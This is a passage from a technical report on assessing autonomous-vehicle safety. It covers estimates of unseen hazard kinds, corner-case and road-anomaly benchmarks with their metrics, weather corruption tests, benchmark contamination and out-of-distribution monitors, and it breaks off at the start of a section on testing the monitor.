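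Even complete coverage of a list of test conditions does not show what the list omits. *Coverage Driven Metrics* describes a test vehicle in Australia that misjudged its distance to kangaroos because its software assumed that an animal's feet are on the ground. A developer could have tested every combination of weather, road and animal on its list, over a billion simulated miles, and still missed this fault if the list had no kangaroos. Such hazards belong to the class that the safety standard ISO 21448 treats as both unknown and hazardous, described in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023).

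A list is still useful for finding faults in situations that engineers already expect. According to *Coverage Driven Metrics*, covering the known cases can be enough for a system that helps a human driver, since catching 90% of the driver's mistakes is a gain, but not for a vehicle with no driver to handle the rest. Practitioners interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) described continually adding scenarios from road data and simulation, but none reported an established method for deciding when they had enough.

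### What counts as one kind

Every estimate in this section depends on how engineers sort events into kinds. If they grouped the 100,000 kinds in Koopman's larger system into 100 broad categories, each category would appear about ten times in the record. The Good–Turing estimate would fall from 99% to nearly zero, but the vehicle would be no safer. Sorting too finely raises the estimate, because every encounter is unique if its description includes the exact position of every leaf.

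To judge whether testing and fixing will work, engineers should count two encounters as the same kind if a fix for one would also handle the other. They can check this by fixing the software with some examples of a proposed kind and testing it on the rest. If a fix for a towed pickup does not help with a car on a dolly, the two are separate kinds.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, estimate the total probability of states with fewer than a chosen number of examples. Their results from wearable motion sensors show how strongly this estimate depends on the definition of a state. They first defined a state by the wearer's activity alone, then added the sensor's tilt, and then the intensity of the movement. The number of states rose from 14 to 44 to 78, and the estimate rose with it. With still finer definitions, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than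 five examples.

The 95% figure is weaker evidence about unseen states than it appears, because Pal and colleagues calculated their results from observed frequencies, which give any state missing from the data a probability of zero. The figure therefore measures how thinly the data covers the states it contains. They also propose weighting each state by the harm a failure there would cause, which is useful for a list of known states but can't be applied to hazards nobody has thought of.

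Counting camera frames instead of encounters would make the Good–Turing estimate too low. If one kangaroo appears in 60 frames, its kind is counted 60 times instead of once, so it no longer adds to the estimated missing mass. That estimate could be zero even if the car encountered each kind in the record only once.

### Changing roads and changing software

The Good–Turing estimate also assumes that future events are drawn independently from the same distribution as past ones, but surprises often arrive together. Koopman, Kane and Black, in a 2019 paper excerpted on the same blog as *Coverage Driven Metrics*, give wildfires, blizzards and unusual-looking pedestrians at Halloween as examples. A test that runs from January to September misses Halloween, while one that includes it may record dozens of people in costume on a single night, making costumes look common and well covered.

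New vehicles, road layouts and habits create kinds of situations that did not exist during earlier testing. Software updates can also change which kinds count as surprises, because a surprise is a situation that a particular version handles badly. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman lists these as separate reasons why earlier driving experience may no longer apply.

Koopman's comparison assumes that every fix works and introduces no new faults. In the system with 100,000 kinds of surprise, the 995 fixes together prevent about one surprise every 100 million miles, so one new fault occurring at that rate would cancel their benefit. Engineers therefore need to rerun old tests after a fix to look for new faults, but a pass rules out only the bugs those tests can find. The 2019 paper cites this limit as the "pesticide paradox".

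### Is driving really heavy-tailed?

The evidence that driving surprises have a heavy tail is mostly indirect. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his 2018 slides. *Coverage Driven Metrics* gives no data for its 90/10 rule, in which the most common 10% of edge cases cause 90% of the problems.

Some objects in nuScenes are much more common than others, with a 1,670-fold gap between classes, but this gap does not measure how many kinds of surprise exist, because a detector may handle a rare object well and fail on a common one.

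In his later essay on edge cases, Koopman argues that companies have in effect conceded the point by relying on remote staff to help vehicles in situations the software cannot resolve. This is reasonable evidence that companies expect unfamiliar situations to keep arising, but they would also need remote staff if a modest number of known problems were hard to fix.

The recall records suggest that some surprises recur. Waymo's vehicles hit gates, chains and similar barriers 16 times. If those barriers are one kind of surprise, the record fits the unequal case, where a few kinds recur often and thousands of others hardly ever appear. It does not fit a system with 100,000 equally rare kinds, in which even three surprises of the same kind among 1,000 would be unlikely. But recalls are a biased sample, since a regulator is more likely to notice a failure that happens 16 times than one that happens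 once.

A developer with a large fleet could investigate the question directly. It would need to log the kind and mileage of every surprise, including repeats of kinds it had already fixed, and publish how many kinds appeared once, twice and more often. None of the driving studies described here reports such counts for surprises. Hauer and colleagues mostly used invented frequencies, and Roßberg and colleagues counted ordinary motorway traffic.

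## Testing on corner-case and road-anomaly datasets

The Good–Turing estimate covers how often a vehicle will meet a new kind of hazard, but not how well it will handle one. Public datasets of unusual road scenes provide some evidence of how well it will. They gather many odd objects in a few hundred or thousand images, so a developer can test a model on strollers, dogs and fallen cargo without driving millions of miles to find them. Models usually score far worse on these datasets than on ordinary test data, partly because of how researchers build the datasets and score the results.

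### How researchers build the datasets

Researchers mine driving recordings, stage scenes, paste objects into existing photographs, or collect pictures from the internet.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *CODA*, mined three driving datasets. They looked for unfamiliar objects that blocked the vehicle's path or were about to. An object counted as unfamiliar if it fell outside the usual classes or was an odd example of one. Their dataset, CODA, has 1,500 images containing 5,937 such objects in 34 classes. Most of the images come from ONCE, a collection of a million images from Chinese cities, which software narrowed down in four steps:

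1. It removed the lidar points on the ground and grouped the rest into objects.
2. It projected each object into the camera image and drew a box around it.
3. It discarded boxes that mostly covered background, such as buildings, walls, fences, poles and vegetation.
4. It discarded boxes that matched a car, pedestrian or other common road user that an existing detector had found.

This left nearby objects that the detector had not recognised. About 10% of the images still had a candidate. People reviewed those images and kept 1,057, roughly 0.1% of the original million. They chose the other 443 images by hand from KITTI, recorded in Germany, and nuScenes.

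These choices limit what CODA can test. Removing ground points filters out tin cans and small branches, but probably also some flat hazards that matter more. Discarding walls, fences and poles would tend to exclude utility poles in alleys and closed gates, the kinds of hazard behind two of Waymo's recalls. Discarding objects that one detector recognised makes the test especially hard for similar detectors. Most of the labelled objects are cones, barriers and other traffic facilities, although these are common on real roads.

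The older datasets are smaller or less realistic. Li and colleagues compare several, with rough estimates for some of the object counts:

| Dataset | How researchers built it | Images | Unusual objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODA | Mined from driving recordings | 1,500 | 5,937 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Photographs from Lost and Found, which staged small objects | 375 | About 500 |
| Fishyscapes Static | Pasted objects onto street photographs | 1,030 | About 1,200 |
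| StreetHazards | Computer graphics | 1,500 | About 1,500 |
| BDD-Anomaly | Treated trains and motorcycles in ordinary recordings as anomalies | 361 | 4,476 |

"Anomaly" can mean different things in different datasets. A motorcycle is an anomaly in BDD-Anomaly only because the researchers left it out of the training classes. An object pasted into an image may have unnatural edges or lighting that a model can learn to spot, and newer, computer-generated images have the same problem. SegmentMeIfYouCan, another widely used benchmark, has separate tracks for varied, visually striking anomalies and for small, realistic obstacles on the road.

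A large dataset can also contain few very hard scenes. For *nuReasoning*, a language model scored the difficulty of candidate clips, and people then checked those that scored 5 or more out of 10. Of the final 20,000 clips, 81.3% scored 5 or 6, and only 0.4% (about 80) scored 9 or 10. Work zones make up a large share of the dataset, so an average over it depends heavily on how a model handles them.

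### Average recall and average precision

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds. Testers measure the overlap between this box and the correct one by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. Average recall (AR) is the percentage of objects found, averaged over ten overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%. A low AR can therefore mean missed objects, loosely drawn boxes, or both. The best detector in Li and colleagues' tests had an AR of 12.8% on CODA, but it found 23.2% of the objects at the 50% threshold.

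Average precision (AP) penalises false alarms as well as missed objects. Li and colleagues used recall on CODA because they had labelled only the unusual objects that obstructed the vehicle. If they had used precision, a correct box around an ordinary parked car would have counted as a false alarm.

A detector can raise its recall by drawing more boxes. Li and colleagues tested two detectors trained on the driving dataset SODA10M. RetinaNet drew an average of 86 boxes per image and had an average recall of 11.9%, while Cascade R-CNN drew 21 and had an average recall of 8.3%. When limited to ten boxes per image, they scored 5.4% and 5.5%. That limit is harsh, because ordinary cars can use up the ten boxes, but the result shows that the first comparison favoured the detector that drew more.

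### Standard detectors on CODA in 2022

Li and colleagues tested each detector on data similar to its training set ("home") and then, without further training, on CODA. All figures are percentages.

| Detector and training data | Home AP | Home AR | CODA AR, all objects | CODA AR, common classes | CODA AR, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, BDD100K | 28.6 | 40.4 | 12.8 | 27.5 | 9.7 |
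| Cascade R-CNN, BDD100K | 32.4 | 41.4 | 10.4 | 25.7 | 6.9 |
| Cascade R-CNN, SODA10M | 39.4 | 51.6 | 8.3 | 27.2 | – |
| Sparse R-CNN, Waymo | 38.8 | 49.8 | 10.1 | 29.5 | 7.6 |
| Cascade Swin, Waymo | 44.2 | 49.0 | 5.4 | 21.8 | 4.3 |
| ORE, SODA10M | 49.2 | 59.7 | 8.3 | 18.5 | 3.4 |

Common classes here are mainly pedestrians, cyclists and ordinary vehicles. The score for all objects does not depend on labels, so a detector gets credit for drawing a box around a dog even if it labels the dog a pedestrian.

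Of the three Cascade and Sparse detectors that Li and colleagues trained on Waymo, Cascade Swin had the highest AP on Waymo but the lowest recall on CODA, so a developer who chose a detector by its ordinary AP could pick one that finds fewer unusual objects. With ten boxes per image, however, recall was 4.4% for Cascade Swin and 4.7% for Sparse R-CNN, so most of the gap again came from boxes beyond the first ten.

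### What the drop shows

A drop such as RetinaNet's, from 40.4% to 12.8%, combines several effects. Even on common classes, which it had learned, RetinaNet scored only 27.5%, probably mainly because the streets and cameras were unfamiliar and the selected examples were unusually difficult. This part of the drop suggests that the detector does not cope well with new versions of things it should know.

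The much lower scores on other classes are partly due to a mismatch between training and testing. A detector with a fixed list of labels is usually trained to treat everything else as background. If strollers were not on its list, it has learned to ignore them, but CODA scores it on finding them. More than 90% of CODA's objects are outside the common classes, so this effect dominates the overall score. Li and colleagues suggest that detectors trained on BDD100K did best because that dataset has the longest list of classes. Missing these objects is still a hazard if the vehicle depends on such a detector alone. ORE, designed to mark unfamiliar objects as "unknown", found few of them.

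A vehicle may still detect an object with other sensors when its camera score is low. Li and colleagues tested their own mining software as a detector on the hand-selected KITTI part of CODA. Using lidar as well as the camera, it found 44.9% of large unusual objects at the 50% overlap threshold, while the camera-based Faster R-CNN found 8.3%. A vehicle that brakes for any solid cluster of lidar points might avoid many objects that its camera software cannot identify.

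The scores also don't measure how often detectors fail on the road. The AR of 12.8% applies to images that researchers selected because they were difficult, and those from ONCE were about one in a thousand of the original collection. A developer can use the score to compare detectors on these objects or to find a weakness. To estimate how often the weakness would matter, the developer also needs to know how often its vehicles meet such objects.

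### Detectors that can name more objects

The 2022 results are now mostly of historical interest, because newer detectors are not limited to the classes in one driving dataset. *VL-SAM-V2* (Lin and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two types. An open-set detector, also called open-vocabulary, detects the categories a person types in, including ones it never saw labelled in training. An open-ended detector produces its own list of what is in the image. An open-set detector given the list "vehicle, pedestrian" still ignores a wild animal, so it can detect animals only if someone thought to list them beforehand.

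*Training-Free Open-Ended Object Detection and Segmentation via Attention as Prompts* (2024) reports CODA scores for both types:

| System | Type | AR (%) | Objects found at 50% overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | Open-set | 12.6 | 21.7 |
| YOLO-World | Open-set | 16.1 | 26.2 |
| LLaVA-Grounding | Open-ended | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| VL-SAM | Open-ended | 40.1 | 90.1 |

VL-SAM uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to list every object in an image. It locates the objects using the model's attention, a record of which parts of the image influenced each word, and a separate segmentation model outlines them. The segmentation model's outlines were imperfect, so it scored only 54.1% even when the researchers gave it the correct boxes. VL-SAM achieved about three-quarters of that score, the highest possible with this method.

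Most of the gain came from running VL-SAM repeatedly, on the whole image and on its four quarters, with ten different questions about the scene. Without this repetition, it scored 14.1%, close to the open-set detectors. Repeated questions also give the model more chances to name objects that are not there, which the researchers acknowledge as a weakness. Recall does not penalise such errors. The researchers also describe the system as slow and not ready for practical use. The 90.1% is good evidence that a large vision-language model can recognise most of CODA's objects, but not that a vehicle could use it without constant false alarms.

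Open-ended detection is still less accurate than detection from a given list of categories. On the rare classes of LVIS, a general image dataset with 1,203 categories, Lin and Wang's later system reached an AP of 47.2 with the list and 30.5 without it. Their paper gives no CODA score.

The wording of an open-vocabulary detector's prompt also affects what it misses. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) inserted generated objects at random places on the road. Whether Grounding DINO found them depended mainly on their position in the scene, and the areas where detectors failed changed with the model and the prompt. Developers should therefore treat the prompt as part of the software version and retest after changing it.

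### Describing a hazard and deciding what to do

CODA-LM tests whether a vision-language model can describe unusual scenes, a different skill from drawing boxes around objects. According to *ECCV 2024 W-CODA* (2025), the dataset has about 10,000 images with text that language models wrote and people checked. Models must describe the whole scene, explain why a marked object might affect the vehicle, and suggest how to drive.

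*Towards Safe Mobility* (2026) gives these results, apparently on a ten-point scale:

| Model | Marked object | Whole scene | Driving suggestion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) | 5.07 | 4.37 | 5.20 | 4.88 |
| Qwen3-VL (4 billion parameters) | 6.92 | 4.54 | 6.08 | 5.85 |

The newer model did better despite being smaller, mainly on marked objects and driving suggestions. It gave the best driving suggestions of all the baselines, but other models did better on the two description tasks. A sensible suggestion, such as "slow down", is therefore weak evidence that a model recognised the hazard.

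The task with marked objects also gives the object's position, which a vehicle must find for itself. Its scores therefore cannot replace a detection test.

### Anomaly scores and FPR95

Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan test anomaly segmentation, in which a model scores every pixel by how abnormal it looks. Developers can also run such models in the vehicle as a safeguard, and this use requires further tests.

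FPR95 is the share of normal pixels that a model wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the abnormal ones. Lower is better, but even a low value can mean many false alarms. Suppose an image has 2 million pixels, 4,000 of which belong to a tyre on the road. A model with an FPR95 of 3% flags 3,800 of the tyre's pixels and about 60,000 normal ones, so about 94% of the flagged pixels are false alarms.

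Average precision (AP) depends on how many of the flagged pixels are truly abnormal, so it falls when a model flags many normal ones. AUROC, another common measure, is the chance that a random abnormal pixel gets a higher score than a random normal one. Because abnormal pixels are rare, AUROC can stay high even when most flagged pixels are normal. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports both measures on the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes. An earlier model, Mask2Anomaly, had an AUROC of 93.6 but an AP of only 46.0. The new model raised AUROC to 96.0 and AP to 69.5.

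Recent models score very well on the striking anomalies in SegmentMeIfYouCan. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an AP of 92.8 and an FPR95 of 2.9%, about the same as an earlier method that also needed no retraining. The newer method's gains were larger on small objects, and it reached an AP of 75.0 on Fishyscapes Lost and Found with the help of text prompts for out-of-distribution objects. Small objects on the road therefore remain harder than striking ones and are arguably the more useful test for a vehicle.

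These measures count pixels, so a large object affects the score more than a small one. A model could find every pixel of a fallen sofa, miss a brick, and still get a good score. Some benchmarks also score whole objects, and a developer should report those results when the hazard is small.

### Weather and sensor faults

In a corruption benchmark, software damages an ordinary labelled test set. It adds effects such as fog, rain, glare, blur or noise to camera images, usually at several levels of severity. In lidar data, it can delete points, move them, or add the false echoes that fog produces. The scenes and labels stay the same, so testers can compare a system's results on each clean recording and its damaged copy, and attribute the difference to the damage.

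An average over severity levels can hide poor performance at the highest levels. For example, a detector might find 94%, 92%, 88%, 75% and 41% of pedestrians at five increasing levels of fog. The average is 78%, but the detector misses 59% of pedestrians in the thickest fog. If the ODD excludes thick fog, the developer needs to know which level corresponds to the visibility limit. A label such as "severity 4" is not enough unless someone has matched it to a distance in metres.

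Testers also have to corrupt sensor data consistently, both across sensors and over time. A vehicle that combines camera and lidar data could do well in a test that adds fog only to the camera images, because it can rely on its lidar, which real fog would also affect. Many sensor faults also last for more than one frame. Breitenstein and colleagues list dead pixels, dirt, a leaf on the windscreen, and the badly adjusted headlights of an oncoming car. If the software corrupts a different part of each frame, the detector can miss a pedestrian in one frame and find the same person in the next. A real leaf could hide that person throughout the encounter.

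Artificially corrupting test data also adds no rare objects. If a test set has no wheelchair users, its foggy copy has none either, so the benchmark covers fog only with ordinary road users.

Real recordings of bad conditions avoid doubts about artificial effects, but they are scarcer. Only about 4% of the original CODA images show rain, and 9% show night scenes. *VLM-C4L* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model to find 1,202 images with glare and 2,509 with fog in what must be a larger release of CODA. Glare and fog are not necessarily rare, so developers can often collect such recordings on purpose. For example, a car driving west on a clear evening may face a low sun for the whole journey.

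### Waymo's test of driving behaviour

Xu and colleagues mined Waymo's logs to create the Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving (WOD-E2E), which tests what a vehicle would do. An end-to-end system converts sensor data directly into a driving path, so there may be no list of detected objects to score. The dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, with video from eight cameras. It uses 2,037 segments for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. The segments fall into 11 categories, including construction, cyclists, vehicles cutting in, debris and emergency vehicles.

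In each scene, people score three possible five-second paths. A path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when several problems occur together. The rater feedback score depends on how close the model's path is to one of these paths after three and five seconds. At 11 metres per second or more, a path within 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres lengthways at five seconds gets the full mark, and one 3.6 metres off to the side gets a tenth of it. The final score is the average of the best matches at the two times, with a minimum of 4.

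The best published score was 7.986 in Xu and colleagues' 2025 comparison. *GGDriver* (2026) reports 8.110, and *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reports 8.135. The differences among the leaders are small and depend on the hazard, as *GGDriver*'s comparison shows:

| System | All scenes | Construction | Intersections | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 7.986 | 8.360 | 8.136 | 7.953 | 7.833 |
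| NTR | 7.998 | 8.949 | 8.106 | 7.978 | 7.813 |
| DriveMA | 8.075 | 8.595 | 8.108 | 8.055 | 7.893 |
| GGDriver | 8.110 | 8.768 | 8.224 | 8.100 | 7.854 |

GGDriver has the best overall score, but NTR does better at construction sites and DriveMA does better with cyclists. The table leaves out the other categories, including debris. *HERMES* (2026) reports results for all eleven categories, which is more useful to anyone interested in a particular hazard.

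A system can average 8.1 while scoring 4, the lowest possible score, in one scene out of ten, if it averages about 8.6 in the rest. Under the scoring rules, a path with one safety problem can still earn 8 points, so an average of 8.1 does not mean that the system drives safely 81% of the time. A path that hits someone could score 4, but so could a harmless path that differs from all three rated paths.

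The timing of the test also makes hazards easier to respond to. Xu and colleagues told labellers to choose a moment when the recorded vehicle had already begun to react. The model receives the vehicle's recent path, speed and acceleration, so the start of braking may indicate the right response. A test that starts after the first reaction would be a poor way to find failures like the one in Tempe, where the vehicle did not respond in time.

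Finally, this test is open-loop, meaning the model's choices do not affect what happens next. Xu and colleagues chose this approach because simulating sensors realistically takes so many resources. In a driving simulator where errors could build up, GGDriver's design succeeded on only 45% of 220 short routes, although it beat the other planners in the comparison.

### When test data becomes training data

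Developers can train on public datasets as well as test on them. Hu and colleagues divided their glare and fog images from CODA into training, validation and test sets, so testing the same model later on all of CODA would include images it was trained on. *Towards Safe Mobility* attributes one performance gap between models on CODA-LM partly to training on CODA data that researchers had expanded from 37,000 to 184,000 items.

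*Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026) marks which models in its CODA-LM comparison were fine-tuned on that dataset, which helps readers identify those that had trained on similar questions. But even the developer of a large vision-language model may struggle to rule out that its training data included public test images.

Waymo limits the problem by hiding the raters' scores for the test scenes, though developers can still tune a system to the test through repeated submissions. Developers also train on the metric itself. Poutine's developers used the rater feedback score as the reward in its final training stage, and Xu and colleagues credit this for much of its improvement. Poutine's paths moved closer to those that raters preferred, which is probably better driving in most scenes, but the score is no longer an independent check.

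### Choosing a dataset and reporting the results

A developer can use these datasets as evidence in an assurance argument by following seven steps:

1. List the hazards first, from the ODD, the hazard analysis and past incidents. Otherwise the dataset's categories will determine what the developer considers.
2. Match the dataset to the claim. CODA suits a claim about detecting obstacles with cameras, while a claim about braking needs a test of the vehicle's response.
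3. Compare the dataset with the ODD, including country, road type, light, weather and camera position. Remove scenes outside the ODD and record how many remain for each hazard.
4. Check whether the model, or any model it builds on, trained on the dataset, and whether engineers have already used its failures to change the software.
5. Run the same version on ordinary test data with the same metric, and score familiar and unfamiliar classes separately.
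6. Count independent encounters for each hazard, and report misses and false alarms with an upper bound on the miss rate.
7. Keep hazards with no examples in the table.

Vision-language models may speed up the comparison with the ODD. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) tested whether they could find elements such as roads, buildings and standard signs in street images. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.7% of them, but only 71% of its detections were correct, compared with 82% of GPT-4o's. These elements are common and easy to see. For a rare element, false detections could outnumber real examples even at a low false-detection rate, so people need to check what the model finds.

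For the invented pedestrian detector, the results might look like this:

| Hazard | Source | Encounters | Missed | 95% upper bound on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person pushing a bicycle | Driving logs | 40 | 2 | 15% |
| Person lying in the road | Staged with dummies | 60 | 0 | 5% |
| Pedestrian in front of a low sun | Driving logs | 200 | 5 | 5% |
| Wheelchair user | None found | 0 | – | None (100%) |

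Pooling the rows would give 7 misses in 300 encounters, or 2.3%. That figure would change if the developer staged more encounters with dummies, even if the detector stayed the same.

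## Using out-of-distribution detection for untested inputs

Developers can report separate test results only for cases they have thought of, such as wheelchair users, so the results leave out hazards that nobody has imagined. The usual answer is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Extra software in the vehicle, called a monitor, flags inputs that differ from the training data so that the vehicle can respond cautiously to something it can't identify.

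### The argument and its four premises

Human drivers do something similar. Koopman recalls seeing a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle. Something about the scene felt risky, so he slowed down. When he looked more closely, he noticed that the dog was on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash he could not see. If he had driven between them, he would have snagged the leash. He could respond safely without having met this situation before or understanding it.

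The argument for a monitor is that developers don't have to test every input. They test the familiar ones thoroughly, the monitor separates those from the rest, and the vehicle slows down, stops or asks for help when it meets anything else. If this works, developers can replace an endless list of hazards with one function that they can build and test. It depends on four premises:

1. The monitor flags the inputs that are dangerous.
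2. It flags them early enough for the vehicle to respond.
3. It rarely flags anything else.
4. The response is safe.

The Tempe crash shows how much depends on the last premise. Uber's software at times labelled the pedestrian "other" and then treated her as stationary.

### How the main kinds of detector work

The simplest detectors use the confidence of the vehicle's existing classifier. The classifier gives each class a raw score, or logit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The detector flags the input if the highest probability is below a threshold. For example, if an object scores 6 for "vehicle", 2 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "cyclist", softmax gives "vehicle" about 98%. But softmax depends only on the gaps between scores. An object that scores −4, −8 and −9 also gets 98% for "vehicle", even though it matches none of the classes well. Some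 detectors therefore use the highest raw score instead.

Feature-distance detectors use the features from which the classifier calculates its scores. Engineers record the average features of each class in the training data and how much the features vary. The detector measures the distance from a new input's features to the nearest class average and flags the input if that distance is large. The usual measure, the Mahalanobis distance, takes this variation into account, so a feature 4 units from the average counts as far away if it usually varies by 1 unit, but not if it usually varies by 4.

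Reconstruction detectors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. Engineers train it on normal images, so it should rebuild those well and unfamiliar ones badly. The detector flags an image if the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt versions exceeds a threshold. A related method predicts the next video frame from the previous ones and measures the error. According to Breitenstein and colleagues, researchers mostly use this method to find unusual sequences of events, such as a person suddenly stepping into the road.

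In outlier training, engineers add images they know to be abnormal and train the classifier to be unsure about them. With three classes, the target for each abnormal image is a probability of one third per class. Training minimises the ordinary classification error on normal images plus a weighted penalty for departing from that even split on abnormal ones. A confidence threshold should then flag similar images when the vehicle is on the road.

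### What the detectors measure

All four methods measure something related to whether an input is unfamiliar, rather than unfamiliarity itself, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues. A classifier trained only to distinguish trucks from cars may confidently label a dog as a truck, because nothing in its training required it to learn what makes a dog different from both.

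Low confidence means the model is unsure which known class fits, and this can happen with ordinary inputs. Many images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, contain objects from several classes. Models were less confident about these images than about others, even though they came from the same collection as the training data. When Li and colleagues tested whether confidence-based detectors could distinguish these images from images of unfamiliar objects, the detectors had an AUROC of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

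Accepting an unfamiliar input as normal is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. Across 14 image models, confidence-based detectors set to accept 95% of normal images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues call this second figure FPR@95, but the FPR95 used for road anomalies measures false alarms.

Feature distance has a similar weakness. In one test, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks had to recognise dogs as unfamiliar. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance did barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.537. Even when some features distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, the detector cannot identify those features. Choosing the most informative features improved AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but this required examples of the abnormal images, and the best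 features for one kind of abnormal image were worse for others.

Outlier training helps mainly with inputs that resemble the chosen outliers. Li and colleagues tested a related method that adds an "anything else" class, training a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. Outlier training also reduced a small network's accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by over 10%. The equivalent in a vehicle would be a detector that gets worse at recognising pedestrians in fog after being trained to be unsure about strange images.

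Li and colleagues raise a related objection to models that estimate how probable an input is under the training data, though reconstruction detectors were not a main focus of these experiments. Suppose normal values cluster around 0 and abnormal ones around 2. An accurate model of the normal values gives −2 and 2 the same low probability, though nearly all the abnormal values are positive. In several tests, better models of normal data were no better at detecting abnormal data, and sometimes worse.

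These experiments used general photographs, and the critique applies most strongly to networks that learned only a few classes. Li and colleagues agree that training on many more classes usually helps. Yet even the features of the largest model they tried, pretrained on internet-scale data, did not fully separate ImageNet from a similar-looking set of unfamiliar objects. A classifier they trained on examples of both still fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC.

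Recent road-anomaly models score higher than earlier ones on benchmarks such as SegmentMeIfYouCan. But researchers chose the benchmark images because they contain anomalies, so the scores do not measure how often a model would raise an alarm in an ordinary mile of driving, which matters more for a monitor.

### How rare hazards produce many false alarms

Suppose a vehicle tracks 10 objects per mile and meets one novel hazard every 100,000 miles, so it tracks a million objects for each hazard. A monitor with an FPR95 of 5%, counted per object, catches 95% of the hazards and wrongly flags 5% of the normal objects. That is about 50,000 false alarms per hazard, or one false alarm every two miles.

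A vehicle that stopped at every alarm would be useless if false alarms were common. To have only one false alarm every 1,000 miles, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than 1 in 10,000 normal objects, a rate 500 times lower than 5%. Developers can test whether a monitor meets this limit with relatively little driving, because normal objects are plentiful. If it raised no false alarms on 30,000 of them, which would take about 3,000 miles of driving, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate would be 1 in 10,000.

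The same false-alarm rate is much less of a problem when engineers use the detector in the laboratory to search recordings, a second use described by both Breitenstein and colleagues and Bolte and colleagues. If a reviewer needs two seconds to dismiss each false alarm, 50,000 of them take about 28 hours, which is a reasonable amount of time to spend finding a new hazard to add to the training or test data. The search will still miss hazards that the detector misclassifies with high confidence.

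### Filtering by time and relevance

The calculation above assumes one decision per object. If the monitor instead judged every camera image separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, it would wrongly flag 95% of the objects that stay in view for 60 images. Requiring five alarms in a row would reduce false alarms to about one per 60,000 objects, or one every 6,000 miles, if they occurred independently. At ten images a second, this rule would delay the alarm by about half a second, during which a car at 45 mph travels 10 metres.

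In practice, false alarms are not independent across images, because the same odd feature of an object usually remains visible. A car with a large advertisement on its side may look strange in every image. If 1% of normal objects look strange throughout, and the time filter removes every other false alarm, the vehicle still has a false alarm every ten miles. Making the filter wait longer would not reduce that rate.

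Relevance can remove more. Bolte and colleagues propose combining the error in predicting the next image with a second network that labels every pixel, so that the monitor responds only to unpredictable movement by a relevant kind of object near the car's path. If only 1 in 50 of the remaining false alarms concerns an object in or near the path, the totals look like this:

| Stage | Miles between false alarms | False alarms per hazard |
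|---|---|---|
| One decision per object, 5% false alarms | 2 | 50,000 |
| After the time filter | 10 | 10,000 |
| After the relevance filter | 500 | 200 |

The percentages in the last two rows are invented, and a developer would need to measure its own. The table also assumes that the filters never discard a real hazard, which is doubtful. Bolte and colleagues count only people, riders and vehicles as relevant, so a mattress or a fallen tree would not qualify. They acknowledge that networks tend to assign unknown objects to a known class, but leave that problem to a future detector. Judging relevance by location requires predicting where the object is going, and such predictions may be least reliable for unfamiliar objects. Uber used a relevance filter of this kind when it treated "other" objects as irrelevant until they were in the vehicle's path.

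Whether 200 false alarms per hazard is acceptable depends on the response. It probably is if the vehicle only slows slightly, but if it brakes hard, another vehicle may hit it from behind. The monitor catches 95% of hazards, so it makes about 210 unnecessary stops for each hazard it catches. If one in 210 of those stops causes a crash as bad as the one the monitor prevents, the monitor does no good overall. This gives developers a strong incentive to delay or weaken the response, as Uber did when it suppressed braking for a second.

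### Unfamiliar inputs and dangerous ones

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not be a perfect detector of danger, because the two overlap only partly.

| | The software handles it well | The software handles it badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | Most driving; no alarm needed | No alarm, although the vehicle needs one |
| **Unfamiliar input** | A false alarm, for example over a pedestrian in fancy dress whom the software detects normally | The case the monitor exists for |

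Stopped school buses belong in the top right cell because they are common, yet Waymo's vehicles had trouble with them. So does the utility pole in Phoenix, if the "damage score" was also wrong for ordinary poles. A monitor that checks one object at a time can also miss new combinations of familiar things. A person, a pole and a stop sign are each normal, and so are a person and a dog. Koopman slowed down because something about the scene felt risky, but many object detectors would have reported only a person and a dog.

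A developer should therefore also monitor for signs that the software is failing, whether or not the input is new. These signs include a label that keeps changing, as in Tempe, and disagreement between camera and lidar. These checks do not detect a consistent mistake that all the sensors share.

### Testing the monitor

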